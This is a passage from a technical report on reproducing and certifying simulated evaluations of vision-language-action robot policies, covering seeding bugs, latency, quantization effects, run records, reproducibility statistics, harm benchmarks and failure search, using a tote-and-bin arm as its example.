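In three of the bugs, the seed doesn't determine all the random choices. RoboTwin's seed doesn't fix the choice of instruction, so the same scene can come with different wording. VLABench doesn't pass the seed to its scene generator, and LIBERO-Plus can shuffle its tasks before it sets the seed.

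In RoboTwin and RoboCasa, a scene depends on what the program did earlier. RoboTwin adjusts the range in which clutter may appear and then stores the adjusted range, so the adjustments accumulate across episodes. RoboCasa's scenes depend on earlier resets. Bugs like these matter more when a laboratory runs episodes in parallel. vla-eval can divide 2,000 LIBERO episodes among 50 containers and batch the model's calls, which cuts the time from about 14 hours to 18 minutes. With RoboTwin's bug, a laboratory that used 50 containers would get different clutter from one that used a single container. Starting each episode from a fresh copy of the original range fixes this bug.

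The sixth bug affects disputes about old results. In some RoboCasa tasks, reloading a saved successful state can produce a failure verdict, because the robot and objects return to their saved places but the checker uses target positions from a newly generated scene. A saved episode is therefore usable as evidence only if the laboratory saves the checker's targets with it.

The last bug is that LIBERO doesn't fix the version of its physics engine, MuJoCo, which also draws the camera images. Using version 3.3.2 instead of 3.8.1 raised π0.5's success at picking up a bowl from 62% to 88%, because the model received slightly different images. LIBERO's four suites contain 40 tasks, so a 26-point error on one task moves the overall score by less than 0.7 points. A laboratory that compares only overall scores would probably miss it.

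Seeding problems also occur outside VLA benchmarks. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a paper on robots that run programs written by language models, reports that objects could be in different places when the robot retried a task. In later experiments, the researchers seeded every reset and used a single software build for each comparison.

Two laboratories can avoid most of these problems by comparing their episodes. Before any policy runs, each saves the instruction, the object positions and masses, and the checker's targets for every episode, all of which should match exactly. The first camera images need a small tolerance because graphics processors (GPUs) may draw the same scene slightly differently.

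### How a rounding difference becomes a failed episode

Two runs with identical settings and scenes can still diverge. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the GPU handles at once.

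Language models can give different answers to identical requests, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists batching and the division of work among GPU cores as causes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the probabilities a model calculates can shift between runs even when the chosen word stays the same. These shifts matter little for a chatbot if its words don't change, but when a robot policy outputs continuous movements, a small numerical shift directly changes the commands sent to the arm.

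The arm then ends up in a slightly different position than in the other run, so the next camera image differs slightly, which changes the next action. The policy often corrects the deviation, but at some moments a small difference decides between two outcomes, such as whether a finger catches the edge of a box or slides past it, or whether the gripper closes now or one action chunk later. Two runs that differed in the sixth decimal place can therefore end with the item in the bin in one run and on the floor in the other.

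Policies that start from random noise add another source of variation. If a model server draws the noise for all episodes from one generator, the noise for each episode depends on which other episodes share its batch.

Exact repetition is possible under tight control. In *GzDRL* (2026), which trains controllers in the Gazebo simulator, five training runs with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that special GPU routines can also make a language model's outputs identical regardless of the batch. Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs, but it is much harder across different computers. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that some simulators that run many scenes at once on a GPU are themselves non-deterministic.

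The differences largely cancel out over many episodes. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports running the same simulated tests on three graphics cards, with success rates that had a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points overall and 1.1 points for any one group of abilities. All three cards were RTX 4090s, so the result doesn't show what happens on a different type. Wang and colleagues ran LIBERO three times with each of six models and found standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.65 points in the overall score and up to 1.5 points in a single suite. A gap of several points between two large runs is therefore unlikely to come from rounding alone.

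### Where the time goes

The speed of the computer is harder to reproduce than the settings. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on two computers small enough to fit on a robot, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor and AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. Each model ran on its ordinary software and processed the same LIBERO scene. One model can generate actions in two ways, which makes 19 configurations.

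| Model | Time per call, Jetson (ms) | Time per call, AMD (ms) | Actions generated per call | Time per action, Jetson (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 | 206 | 30 | 2.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 119 | 297 | 16 | 7.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 250 | 495 | 8 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 405 | 781 | 50 | 8.1 |
| VLA-0 | 6,293 | 17,889 | 8 | 787 |

LIBERO's simulated robot carries out one action every 50 milliseconds. Only ten of the 19 configurations generate actions that fast on the Jetson, and nine on the AMD computer.

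Xu and colleagues divided each call into seven stages, including preparing the images, encoding them, processing the instruction and generating the actions. Generating the actions took the most time in 14 of the 19 configurations on the Jetson. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in latency (the time per call). Latency depended more on how many times the network has to run to produce a chunk of actions. VLA-0 generates its actions as 208 tokens, one after another. GR00T N1.7 is only slightly smaller, but it refines a whole chunk in a few passes and is 53 times faster.

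The software matters as much as the chip. With a smaller workload of ten actions per call, π0.5 took 318 milliseconds on the Jetson with ordinary software and 44 milliseconds with the fastest. Part of the gain came from storing weights in fewer bits. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, preparing the inputs on the main processor took 39% of the call time, up from 12%, and about a third of that preparation time went to waking idle processor cores. Two laboratories with the same Jetson could therefore measure very different delays.

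A certifier can also estimate latency without the hardware. VLA-Perf, a calculator that Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, describe, assigns each operation in the network a time of

t = max(calculations / processor speed, bytes / memory bandwidth)

and adds up these times and any network delays. It predicts 52.6 milliseconds per call for π0 on the Jetson, 31.1 on an RTX 4090 and 3.2 on a B100, a data-centre GPU. It assumes perfectly efficient software. A carefully tuned program on an RTX 4090 reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed, and ordinary software can fall much further short. The calculator is good for ruling out a computer that could never be fast enough, but a run record needs measured times.

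### Delays that a simulator hides

In the usual simulated test, the simulator pauses while the model calculates, so latency doesn't affect the score. VLA-0's LIBERO evaluation carries out only one action per call, so at 6.3 seconds per call on the Jetson, an episode of 300 actions would take more than half an hour with no effect on its score. The pause makes scores easier to repeat on different computers, but objects and people around a real robot can keep moving while the model calculates.

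Suppose a robot takes an image, waits for the model, carries out the whole chunk and then takes the next image. If something changes just after an image is taken, the robot first responds after two model calls and one chunk. For π0.5 on the Jetson with ordinary software, that takes 0.4 + 2.5 + 0.4, or about 3.3 seconds. The version that takes 44 milliseconds per call and generates ten actions responds in about 0.6 seconds. Both versions "keep up" with LIBERO by Xu and colleagues' measure, which covers the average supply of actions, not reaction time.

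Running the model off the robot adds network delay. VLA-Perf predicts 8.4 milliseconds for π0 on a B100 that the robot reaches over Wi-Fi 7, and 273 milliseconds over a 4G link to a distant data centre. A robot can avoid part of the wait by computing the next chunk of actions while carrying out the current one. This allows more model calls per second, but each action is still based on an old image, and Jiang, Clemons and colleagues caution that older images may make actions worse. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues measured task success, so a certifier can't use their figures to estimate how many more episodes would fail on a slower computer.

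A simulated test could measure the effect of these delays if the simulator kept running during each call. The tester would record the delays on the certified computer, including the slow calls, and replay the same list in both laboratories. For OpenVLA-OFT on the Jetson, the median delay is 250 milliseconds, but one call in twenty takes 360 milliseconds or more. The tester can report the score with and without the delays. For the tote-and-bin arm, the difference between the scores should be small when the items lie still and larger when one rolls or a worker moves a bin.

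### Lower precision, compilation and shortcuts

Most methods of speeding up a model change its outputs. One method is to store numbers with fewer bits, and its effect has to be measured for each model because it varies between them. Xu and colleagues compared the actions on 11 camera frames before and after each change. For π0.5, moving from 16 to 8 bits changed a single action value by at most 0.12, and a format that stores some weights in 4 bits changed one by up to 0.68. Repeated calls on the same frame already differed by up to 0.1. GR00T N1.7 was much less sensitive, with changes of at most 0.05 even in the 4-bit format. Moving X-VLA from 32 to 16 bits made it more than eight times faster on the Jetson and changed its actions no more than repeating a call did.

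Compilation, which translates a model's code into faster routines, can make results differ each time the program starts. Xu and colleagues started the same compiled version of π0.5 twice on the Jetson. Some values differed by 2.0 between the two copies, which means that one copy opened the gripper where the other closed it. Repeated calls within one copy differed by less than 0.1, so a laboratory that repeats its calls without restarting the program would miss the problem. The two copies may have differed because the compiler times several versions of each routine at the start and keeps the fastest, which can vary between starts.

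Success rates are available for a third kind of speed-up, which reuses or skips part of the calculation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested three such versions of π0.5 on benchmarks they had repaired. The drop in success rate varies widely across the tasks below.

| Task | Original (%) | ProbeFlow, 1.5 times faster (%) | DP-Cache-Slow, 1.6 times faster (%) | DP-Cache-Fast, 2.6 times faster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
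| LIBERO-Plus, Object tasks with changed cameras | 92.4 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| LIBERO-PRO, changed Spatial tasks | 53.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.8 |
| LIBERO, placing two mugs of realistic mass | 88 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| VLABench, choosing a mahjong tile | 35 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| VLABench, taking out a drink | 31 | 9 | 17 | 12 |

The speed-up barely changes the score on the first two tasks but lowers it by up to 22 points on the last. A manufacturer that tests the original model and ships a faster version can't assume that the score still applies. The same is true of models that reason in words before they act. Skipping the reasoning cuts a DeepThinkVLA call from 2.4 to 0.14 seconds, but Xu and colleagues say that a mode without reasoning needs its own test of task success.

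Simulation can also hide side effects such as jerkier commands. On a task with two bottles, ProbeFlow's commands were 2.2 times as jerky as the original's. The simulated arm still moved slightly more smoothly than with the original, but a real arm moved 1.4 times as jerkily. The simulator adjusts the timing of each path to respect motion limits, which may smooth the motion. The tester should therefore save the model's raw commands as well as the simulated motion.

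### Rules for a traceable run

IndustrialVLA-Bench, the comparison of six models by Wang and colleagues, has the most complete published rules for deciding whether a score is traceable. Its testers use the developer's code and weights wherever they exist. They may add code for tasks such as logging or choosing the GPU, but that code must not change the instructions, images, action scaling, control frequency, resets or episode endings. Each model runs in its own software environment. A manifest file for each score records the number of episodes, the location of the raw log, and the software and hardware details that the certified configuration also needs.

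A score enters the main comparison only if its log exists, the number of episodes matches the benchmark's rules, and the testers have disclosed any change to the code. Failed and partial runs stay on file with a label. Certifiers should copy this last rule especially, because otherwise a laboratory could repeat a test until it passes and delete the failed runs.

Only three of the six models, π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM, have met the standard so far. UnifoLM-VLA-0 counts as a near-reproduction, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and Cosmos Policy await verification. Wang and colleagues exclude Xiaomi-Robotics-0 from strict rankings even though it had the highest LIBERO average, 98.1%. They also warn against treating any of their scores as a safety certification, because the tests leave out collisions, nearby people and hardware limits.

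### A minimum run record

The proposed record below combines the manifest with the errors the other studies found. It covers one run and supplements the list of certified items.

| Part of the record | What to save | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Command and code | Launch command, code versions, container fingerprint, every local change | An undisclosed patch or a different MuJoCo version |
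| Model | Hash of the weights, number format, compiled files | A faster version in place of the certified one |
| Interface | Example observations with the network's exact inputs and outputs | A rotation, cropping or action-format mismatch |
| Inference settings | Batch size, chunk length, actions carried out per call, refinement steps | A different reaction time or order of arithmetic |
| Computer | GPU, processor, drivers, thread count, power setting | A slower or differently rounding machine |
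| Episodes | Seed, instruction, starting state and checker targets for each one | Equal seeds with different scenes |
| Timing | Latency of every call, and whether the simulator paused | A delay that the score hides |
| Results | Raw commands and verdict for each episode, including crashes and repeats | Selective deletion or a wrong total |

vla-eval's result file already covers part of this. Most of the rest is text that software can save automatically, although the raw commands and starting states take more storage.

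### When a re-run counts as reproduced

No standard appears to specify how closely two simulated scores of a VLA model must agree. Jiang, Tan and colleagues distinguish four levels of agreement. The first and strictest requires every number in both runs to be identical. The second requires the same verdict on each episode, and the third requires only that the overall scores match. The fourth requires the second run to follow the documented protocol and produce a score compatible with the first, given the limited number of episodes. They use the fourth level for their own results and advise against relying on identical numbers alone when the hardware differs.

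Requiring the same verdict in each episode would also be too strict for many policies. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports repeat tests of the same weights on a low-cost physical arm, with the same object placements. About 40 verdicts changed, close to the 44 expected from independent draws.

The weakest level has a flaw of its own. If "compatible" only means that the difference could be zero, a very small test will nearly always pass. It is better to set a margin in advance and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie inside it. An acceptance test for the tote-and-bin arm could have four steps:

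1. Pass the example observations through the second laboratory's software. The network's inputs must match apart from rounding, and its actions may differ no more than they do when the manufacturer restarts the certified software. If a restart alone can reverse a gripper command, the manufacturer has to fix that first, for instance by shipping the compiled files.
2. Compare the saved contents of every episode. Instructions, starting states and checker targets must be identical.
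3. Replay saved commands in the saved scenes without the model. The verdicts should agree, and the laboratories investigate each exception.
4. Run at least 2,000 episodes in each laboratory. The 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates must lie within three points either way, and both runs must meet the certificate's pass criterion.

For the interval, Jiang, Tan and colleagues use the Newcombe–Wilson method. It first calculates a 95% interval from L₁ to U₁ for the first success rate p₁, and one from L₂ to U₂ for the second rate p₂. The limits for the difference d = p₁ − p₂ are then

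lower = d − √((p₁ − L₁)² + (U₂ − p₂)²)

upper = d + √((U₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − L₂)²)

If the first laboratory records 1,900 successes in 2,000 episodes and the second records 1,880, the difference is one point and the interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the result counts as reproduced. With 92 and 91 successes in 96 episodes each, the difference is also about one point, but the interval runs from about −6 to 8 points, so the comparison is inconclusive and the laboratories need more episodes. The method treats episodes as independent, so they should use new scenes rather than repeat the same few.

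The three-point margin is a judgement. Correct re-runs on LIBERO mostly fall within one point of the original, while omitting the image crop, the setting error with the smallest effect that Choi and colleagues measured, lowers the score by about three points. With 2,000 episodes and success rates near 95%, a re-run passes if its score differs from the original by no more than about 1.5 points, so the test would usually detect a three-point error. If the published LIBERO scores also came from 2,000 episodes each, five of the six re-runs by Choi and colleagues would pass. The re-run of GR00T N1.6, for which they had to use weights from the user community, would fail.

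Two set-ups can pass the test and still differ. Choi and colleagues measured 97.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO, and Wang and colleagues measured 96.5% over 6,000 episodes. The interval for the difference, about 0.3 to 1.9 points, lies within the margin but excludes zero, so there is probably a small real difference, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of the weights. The laboratories should also compare results for each task and explain any change of more than 20 points, since the MuJoCo error would have passed a test of the overall score.

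Running the model server separately from the simulator helps to find the cause of a failed re-run. The second laboratory can connect its simulator to the first laboratory's model server. If the score recovers, the fault is in the second laboratory's model software or computer. If it doesn't, the simulator is more likely at fault.

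## Testing for harm and searching for failures

Even a success rate that two laboratories have reproduced measures only how often the robot finishes its task, not whether it causes harm along the way. The tote-and-bin arm must also keep unsafe events below 1% of episodes. No standard appears to define a harm test for VLA models, but several research benchmarks from 2026 score harm separately from success. Software-testing researchers have also developed ways to search for scenes in which a policy fails.

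### What a success can hide

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025), three domain experts graded 908 simulated episodes that had counted as successes, drawn from three VLA models on four tasks. In some, the robot collided with objects or dropped things repeatedly before it managed a simple action, and a few successes looked like luck.

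Testers also should not credit a policy for avoiding harm that it was too incompetent to cause. Kim's ROBOGATE combines five measures into a confidence score out of 100. A fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 failed all 68 test scenes, missing the object every time, but it still scored 49, largely because it never collided with anything. A certifier should therefore avoid blended scores and ask for four counts: safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures.

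### Rules that cover the whole movement

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds such counts to existing benchmarks. Its software records forces, positions and angles at every step of an episode and checks them against safety rules afterwards. The tasks, policies, scenes and success checkers stay the same, so the success rates remain comparable with published ones.

They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. The rule on contact force is

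G[0,T] (F(t) < 200 N)

where G means "at every moment", T is the end of the episode and F(t) is the largest contact force at time t. The margin at each moment is 200 − F(t), and the robustness of the rule is the smallest margin in the episode:

ρ = min over t of (200 − F(t))

Robustness is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke the rule, and the absolute value is the margin.

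Suppose the tote-and-bin arm pushes a box against the wall of a bin while the simulator records the force every 0.05 seconds:

| Time (s) | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | 0 | 40 | 150 | 260 | 120 | 30 |
| Margin (N) | 200 | 160 | 50 | −60 | 80 | 170 |

The robustness is −60 newtons, so the episode is unsafe even though the average force is only 100 newtons. If the box still lands in the right bin, the episode is an unsafe success.

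Rules can also have conditions. One limits an object's tilt to 15 degrees, but only while the robot is carrying it. Others limit how far the robot may push objects that aren't part of the task (5 millimetres), how far an object may slip down in the grip (2 centimetres) and how hard the joints may work. There are eight rules, and each task uses only those that make sense for it. For example, the tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a wine bottle into a rack, because that requires a tilt of about 60 degrees.

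A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a force of 201 newtons from one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also calculate a severity between 0 and 1 by dividing the excess over the limit by a fixed amount and capping the result at 1. For force, they divide by 200 newtons, so the example's excess of 60 newtons scores 0.3. If the arm also pushed a neighbouring object by 8 millimetres, 3 more than the limit, they would divide that excess by 5 millimetres to get 0.6. The episode receives the higher of the two scores, 0.6. They caution that equal severities need not mean equal harm, so the number is better for deciding which recordings to watch first than for setting a pass mark.

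A certifier can copy the method but has to derive the limits from the hazard analysis. The 200-newton limit comes from ISO's limits for contact with people, but the simulated scenes contain no people. It would also be too lenient for sustained contact with the worker's hand, for which ISO's limit is 140 newtons. The 5-millimetre rule would be useless in a tote, where pulling out one item nearly always moves the items on top of it.

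Adding a rule is easy by comparison. Fan and colleagues needed fewer than 100 lines of code to add one on twisting loads, and checking 600 stored episodes took 1.3 seconds. They left the rule out of the main scores because they could not justify a limit for it. If testers save every force and position from the start, they can apply new rules from the hazard analysts without running the policy again.

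### High success rates with unsafe episodes

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO, with 800 episodes each. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90% of their episodes, but each of these fifteen also broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of its episodes. VLA-Adapter, the safest of the fifteen, succeeded in 97.6% of its episodes and broke a rule in 18.0%. Nearly all of the episodes in which it broke a rule still counted as successes.

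Results were worse on RoboCasa-365, the kitchen benchmark, where 38% to 56% of successful episodes broke a rule, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine policies, 81.9%, but only about 44% of its episodes were both successful and safe. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, at 12.3% of episodes, mainly because it succeeded in only 32.4%, but its violations were the most severe of any policy's.

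These percentages depend heavily on the limits. With a force limit of 100 newtons, an average of 71% of RoboCasa-365 successes counted as unsafe, compared with 46% at 200 newtons and 26% at 500. Some tasks may also require a violation. Every successful episode of every policy broke a rule when moving an object from a drawer to the counter, so the rule may be wrong for that task. The results are good evidence that success rates don't reflect rough handling, but they don't show that these robots would injure someone in a fifth of their attempts.

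Manufacturers can also train models on the rules. Fan and colleagues took pairs of successful episodes with the same starting scene, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. In tests on LIBERO Spatial tasks with new starting scenes, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

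### The same movement with a different meaning

Force and tilt rules don't catch a robot that gently puts a phone on a hot cooktop. HazardArena, by Chen and colleagues, covers such harms with 51 scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals, privacy and property damage. In one pair of scenes, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the harmless scene and on a cooktop in the dangerous one.

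To count near misses, the software records three events in order:

- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object.
- Commit: the gripper or the object reaches a position from which the harm is close to unavoidable.
- Success: the robot completes the action, which in a dangerous scene means that the harm occurs.

Counting how often models reach the commit stage, the middle event, can change a comparison between them. When told to insert an object into a power outlet, NORA completed the action in 34% of episodes and VLA-Adapter in 36%, so NORA looked marginally safer. But NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of episodes and VLA-Adapter in 46%, so NORA would probably have done more harm with a better grip.

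The researchers also compared early and late versions of each model, trained only on harmless tasks. As the models improved at the harmless tasks, they completed more of the dangerous ones too. In simulation, the final version of π0 completed 36% of harmless tasks and 33% of dangerous ones, and it reached the commit stage in 61% of dangerous scenes. Adding demonstrations of refusal helped, as it had on the physical arm. The model then completed 4% of dangerous tasks and reached the commit stage in 6% of dangerous scenes. The remaining failures were mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe object or a dangerous one.

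For the tote-and-bin arm, a suitable pair would be a tape dispenser and a box cutter of similar size, placed in the same spot in the tote. Testers could count a commit as soon as the arm carries the cutter over the edge of a bin, whether or not it lets go.

### Before, during and after the task

Timing matters as well. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, built 97 simulated tasks around hazards that arise at different stages:

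| Stage | Tasks | Example | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the robot moves the target | 27 | A bottle stands on the coffee can that the robot has to move | 87% |
| During the movement | 40 | A stack of cans blocks the direct path to the bin | 51% |
| After the robot finishes | 30 | A bottle on a shelf stands too close to the edge | 84% |

The tests covered π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that also predict future states of the scene, DreamZero and Cosmos3. Each model ran every task 30 times. Together the models succeeded in 33.7% of episodes, and 71% of those successes were unsafe. The simulation ran for another five seconds after each success, while the robot held still, to catch delayed accidents.

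Every task deliberately includes a direct but unsafe route to the goal, along with at least one safe route, so the 71% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The scoring seems sound. When people judged 240 of the episodes from video, they agreed with about 96% of the software's unsafe verdicts, and the software flagged about 99% of the episodes they judged unsafe.

A general reminder to work safely hardly helped, as 70% of successes were still unsafe. When the prompt described the specific hazard, the success rate fell to 22.0%, and 73% of the successes were unsafe. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a warning in the instruction will remove a hazard, and has to test the warning like any other change.

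Two of the stages are relevant to the tote. Items in the tote overlap, so pulling one out may send another over the side, and an item that the arm leaves on the rim of a bin may fall a few seconds later. A success checker that stops after one second would miss a delayed fall, so the harm test should record for longer.

### Searching for scenes that cause failures

All these benchmarks use scenes that someone designed. A search lets software generate the scenes, and it can find combinations that nobody thought of.

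The simplest method is to generate scenes at random. In *VLATest*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) vary ten features of a scene, including the type, position and orientation of the target, the number of other objects, the lighting and the camera position. The software discards impossible tasks, such as putting an apple inside a can. They generated 18,604 scenes and tested seven models, the newest of which was OpenVLA. The best model picked up the right object in only 34.4% of scenes, but these models date from 2022 to 2024 and newer ones do much better.

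The follow-up tests are more useful to a certifier today. The researchers repeated the 1,434 episodes in which a model had succeeded. Only 61% succeeded again under brighter or dimmer light, and only 34% did with small changes to the camera position. Changing one feature of a scene the robot can handle shows whether that feature matters. Testers who copy this method should also repeat the scenes unchanged, because a policy that varies between runs will fail some of them anyway.

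Testing random scenes wastes episodes where the outcome is nearly certain, so Kim's two-stage search concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. The first stage ran 10,000 episodes with a Franka arm, spread evenly over eight features, including friction, mass and object size. Kim then divided the range of each continuous feature into ten bins and kept those with success rates between 30% and 70%. The second stage ran another 10,000 episodes within the remaining ranges, with extra scenes for slippery objects weighing half a kilogram or more.

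The extra data improved a simple model that predicts failure from the features of a scene. Given one failed and one successful episode, the model rated the failed one as riskier 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4%. The gain is small for 10,000 episodes, though they took only about four and a half hours on one graphics card. The search used a scripted program, not a VLA model. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time may have no bin with a success rate below 70%, so testers of the tote-and-bin arm would probably have to choose a higher band or look for failures directly.

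Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, do the latter with a second model that learns from each result. At first the software picks scenes that differ as much as possible from those it has already run. Once it has seen both a success and a failure, it trains a classifier to predict failures. One version then scores each candidate scene as

score = α × p + (1 − α) × d

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the scene's distance from earlier scenes, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.85 over the run. Suppose scene A has p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, and scene B has p = 0.5 and d = 0.8. Halfway through, with α = 0.5, B wins by 0.65 to 0.55. Near the end, with α = 0.85, A wins by about 0.80 to 0.55. The search therefore explores first and later returns to the weaknesses it has found.

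On a simulated pick-up task with seven objects, GR00T N1.6 failed in 35.6% of random scenes and in 65.3% of the scenes chosen by the best version of the search. For π0, the failure rate rose from 54.0% to 73.7%. Picking varied scenes without the classifier gave almost the same results as random choice, so the increase came from the classifier's predictions. The scenes the search chose also covered about as many object positions as the random ones, which suggests that the search wasn't just repeating one failure.

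### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

Kanwal and colleagues describe the GR00T result as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The policy was the same, and only the choice of scenes changed. Another search tool, *VLAMotor* (2026), produced failures in 1,108 of 1,200 tests, or 92%. A high rate like this means the tool is good at finding failures, but a buyer can't use it to predict how often the robot will fail at work.

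A search near the boundary has the same problem. Pooling the two stages of Kim's search gives a success rate of 48.6%, but that figure depends on how many episodes each stage included and doesn't reflect the work at any particular factory.

Testers can sometimes correct for the choice of scenes by reweighting, which statisticians call importance sampling. Each episode gets a weight

w = p(s) / q(s)

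where p(s) is the probability of scene s under the operating limits and q(s) is the probability with which the testers drew it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the total number of episodes.

Suppose heavy items in slippery film make up 5% of the tote-and-bin arm's expected work, but the testers use them in half of 200 episodes because an earlier search found many failures there. The arm fails in 60 of those 100 episodes and in 2 of the 100 with other items. The raw failure rate is 62/200, or 31%. Each slippery episode has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each other episode a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate is

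(60 × 0.1 + 2 × 1.9) / 200 = 4.9%

The extra episodes with slippery items make that part of the estimate more precise, but one more failure with ordinary items would raise the overall estimate by almost a percentage point. The usual bounds for pass and fail counts don't apply, because the episodes no longer count equally. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives a confidence bound for reweighted results that loosens as the largest allowed weight grows.

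Reweighting is most useful when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would take about 2,800 runs on average to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred.

The method has two conditions that many searches don't meet. The testers must know the probability of drawing each scene, and every scene within the operating limits that could cause a failure must have some chance of being drawn. FATE-VLA chooses each scene based on all earlier results, so the probability of each choice is very hard to calculate. Kim's second stage always includes at least one obstacle, so weighting those episodes can't give the failure rate for an empty table.

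For the tote-and-bin arm, it is simpler to search for failures and estimate the failure rate separately. The testers search first, and the manufacturer either fixes the failures or narrows the operating limits to exclude them. The testers then freeze the policy and draw new scenes from within the operating limits to estimate the failure rate. They list the scenes from the search separately, because a failure that injures someone deserves attention however rare the scene is.

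Deliberate attacks need a separate test. Someone might alter what the cameras see, or word an instruction so that the robot misbehaves. Because an attacker chooses the scene, reweighting results by how often scenes occur in normal work doesn't help. The certifier can hire security testers, record how much access and time they had, and report their results separately. Details that would help an attacker should stay confidential.

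### Which tests have to move to hardware

Simulated forces are approximate. Fan and colleagues note that the physics engine behind both of their benchmarks calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short, hard impacts, and that the size of a simulated force depends partly on the engine. On LIBERO, the typical violation of the force limit lasted a single control step of 0.05 seconds. When they counted only violations that lasted at least two steps, 64% of LIBERO's force violations disappeared, but the fifteen policies with high success rates were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of episodes. A brief peak could be a real blow or a simulation error, and telling them apart requires a physical measurement.

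Simulation may also miss grip failures. None of the 14,400 LIBERO episodes broke the rule against slipping objects. Fan and colleagues then ran SmolVLA 40 times on a real SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and judged the episodes from video. The robot lifted the object in 28 episodes, and in 6 of those the object slipped or fell too early. Four of these 6 still ended with the object in the box and were among the 26 successes. The comparison is rough, because the robot and the exact criterion differed from the simulation and one person labelled the videos, but it is still a good reason not to certify a grip from simulation alone.

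Luo and colleagues add that their simulator doesn't fully capture material damage, deformation, touch, sensor noise or motor errors. The simulator may also cause some of the failures that a search finds. The GR00T version that failed all 68 of Kim's scenes had scored 97.65% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, which run in a different simulator. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenes. The testers should therefore try to reproduce a sample of the failures on the real arm before the manufacturer redesigns anything.

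A proposed division of the work for the tote-and-bin arm is as follows:

| Harm | What simulation can do | What testers measure on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| An item slips or falls | Find risky weights, surfaces and positions | Drops with the real packaging, on video |
| The arm hits or traps a hand | Find the commands that lead to the hardest contact | Force and pressure on a sensor in place of the hand |
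| The arm reacts too late to a hand | Replay recorded delays | Stopping time and distance with a dummy hand |
| The arm damages goods | Rank scenes by contact force | Condition of the items afterwards |
| The arm puts a dangerous item in a bin | Try many items, scenes and wordings | Attempts and commits with blunt replicas |

Some of these measurements need extra equipment. A robot can usually report its own joint torques, but these don't reveal a collision between two loose items. Measuring how far an item has moved requires an external tracking system. The SO-101 has no force sensors, so the video test covered only two of the eight rules. If the certified arm also lacks them, the laboratory has to put sensors in the bins and on the table.

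Physical tests of dangerous scenes also have to be safe for the testers. Chen and colleagues used harmless substitutes for the hazards, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop during every trial. The substitutes have to look real on camera, since a policy might treat an obviously fake blade differently from a real one.

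## How many trials a claim needs and what simulation can add

Physical trials are slow. The tote-and-bin arm has up to 30 seconds for each attempt, and then someone must record the result and arrange the next scene. At two minutes a trial, 300 trials take ten hours. The pass criteria determine how many trials a certificate needs, through a calculation that dates from 1934. Sequential tests and simulation can reduce that number, but some ways of using simulation depend on assumptions that a certifier can hardly check.

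### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the arm fails with the same probability q in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability of exactly j failures in n trials is then

P(j) = C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j trials out of n. The sum P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) is the probability of k failures or fewer. After a test with k failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the largest q for which this sum is at least 5%. Any higher failure rate would produce such a good result less than one time in twenty, so the tester rules it out. Subtracting the bound from 1 gives the lower bound on the success rate.

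With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − q)^n, so the lower bound p on the success rate solves p^n = 0.05. A perfect score on 20 trials therefore supports a claimed success rate of only 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%.

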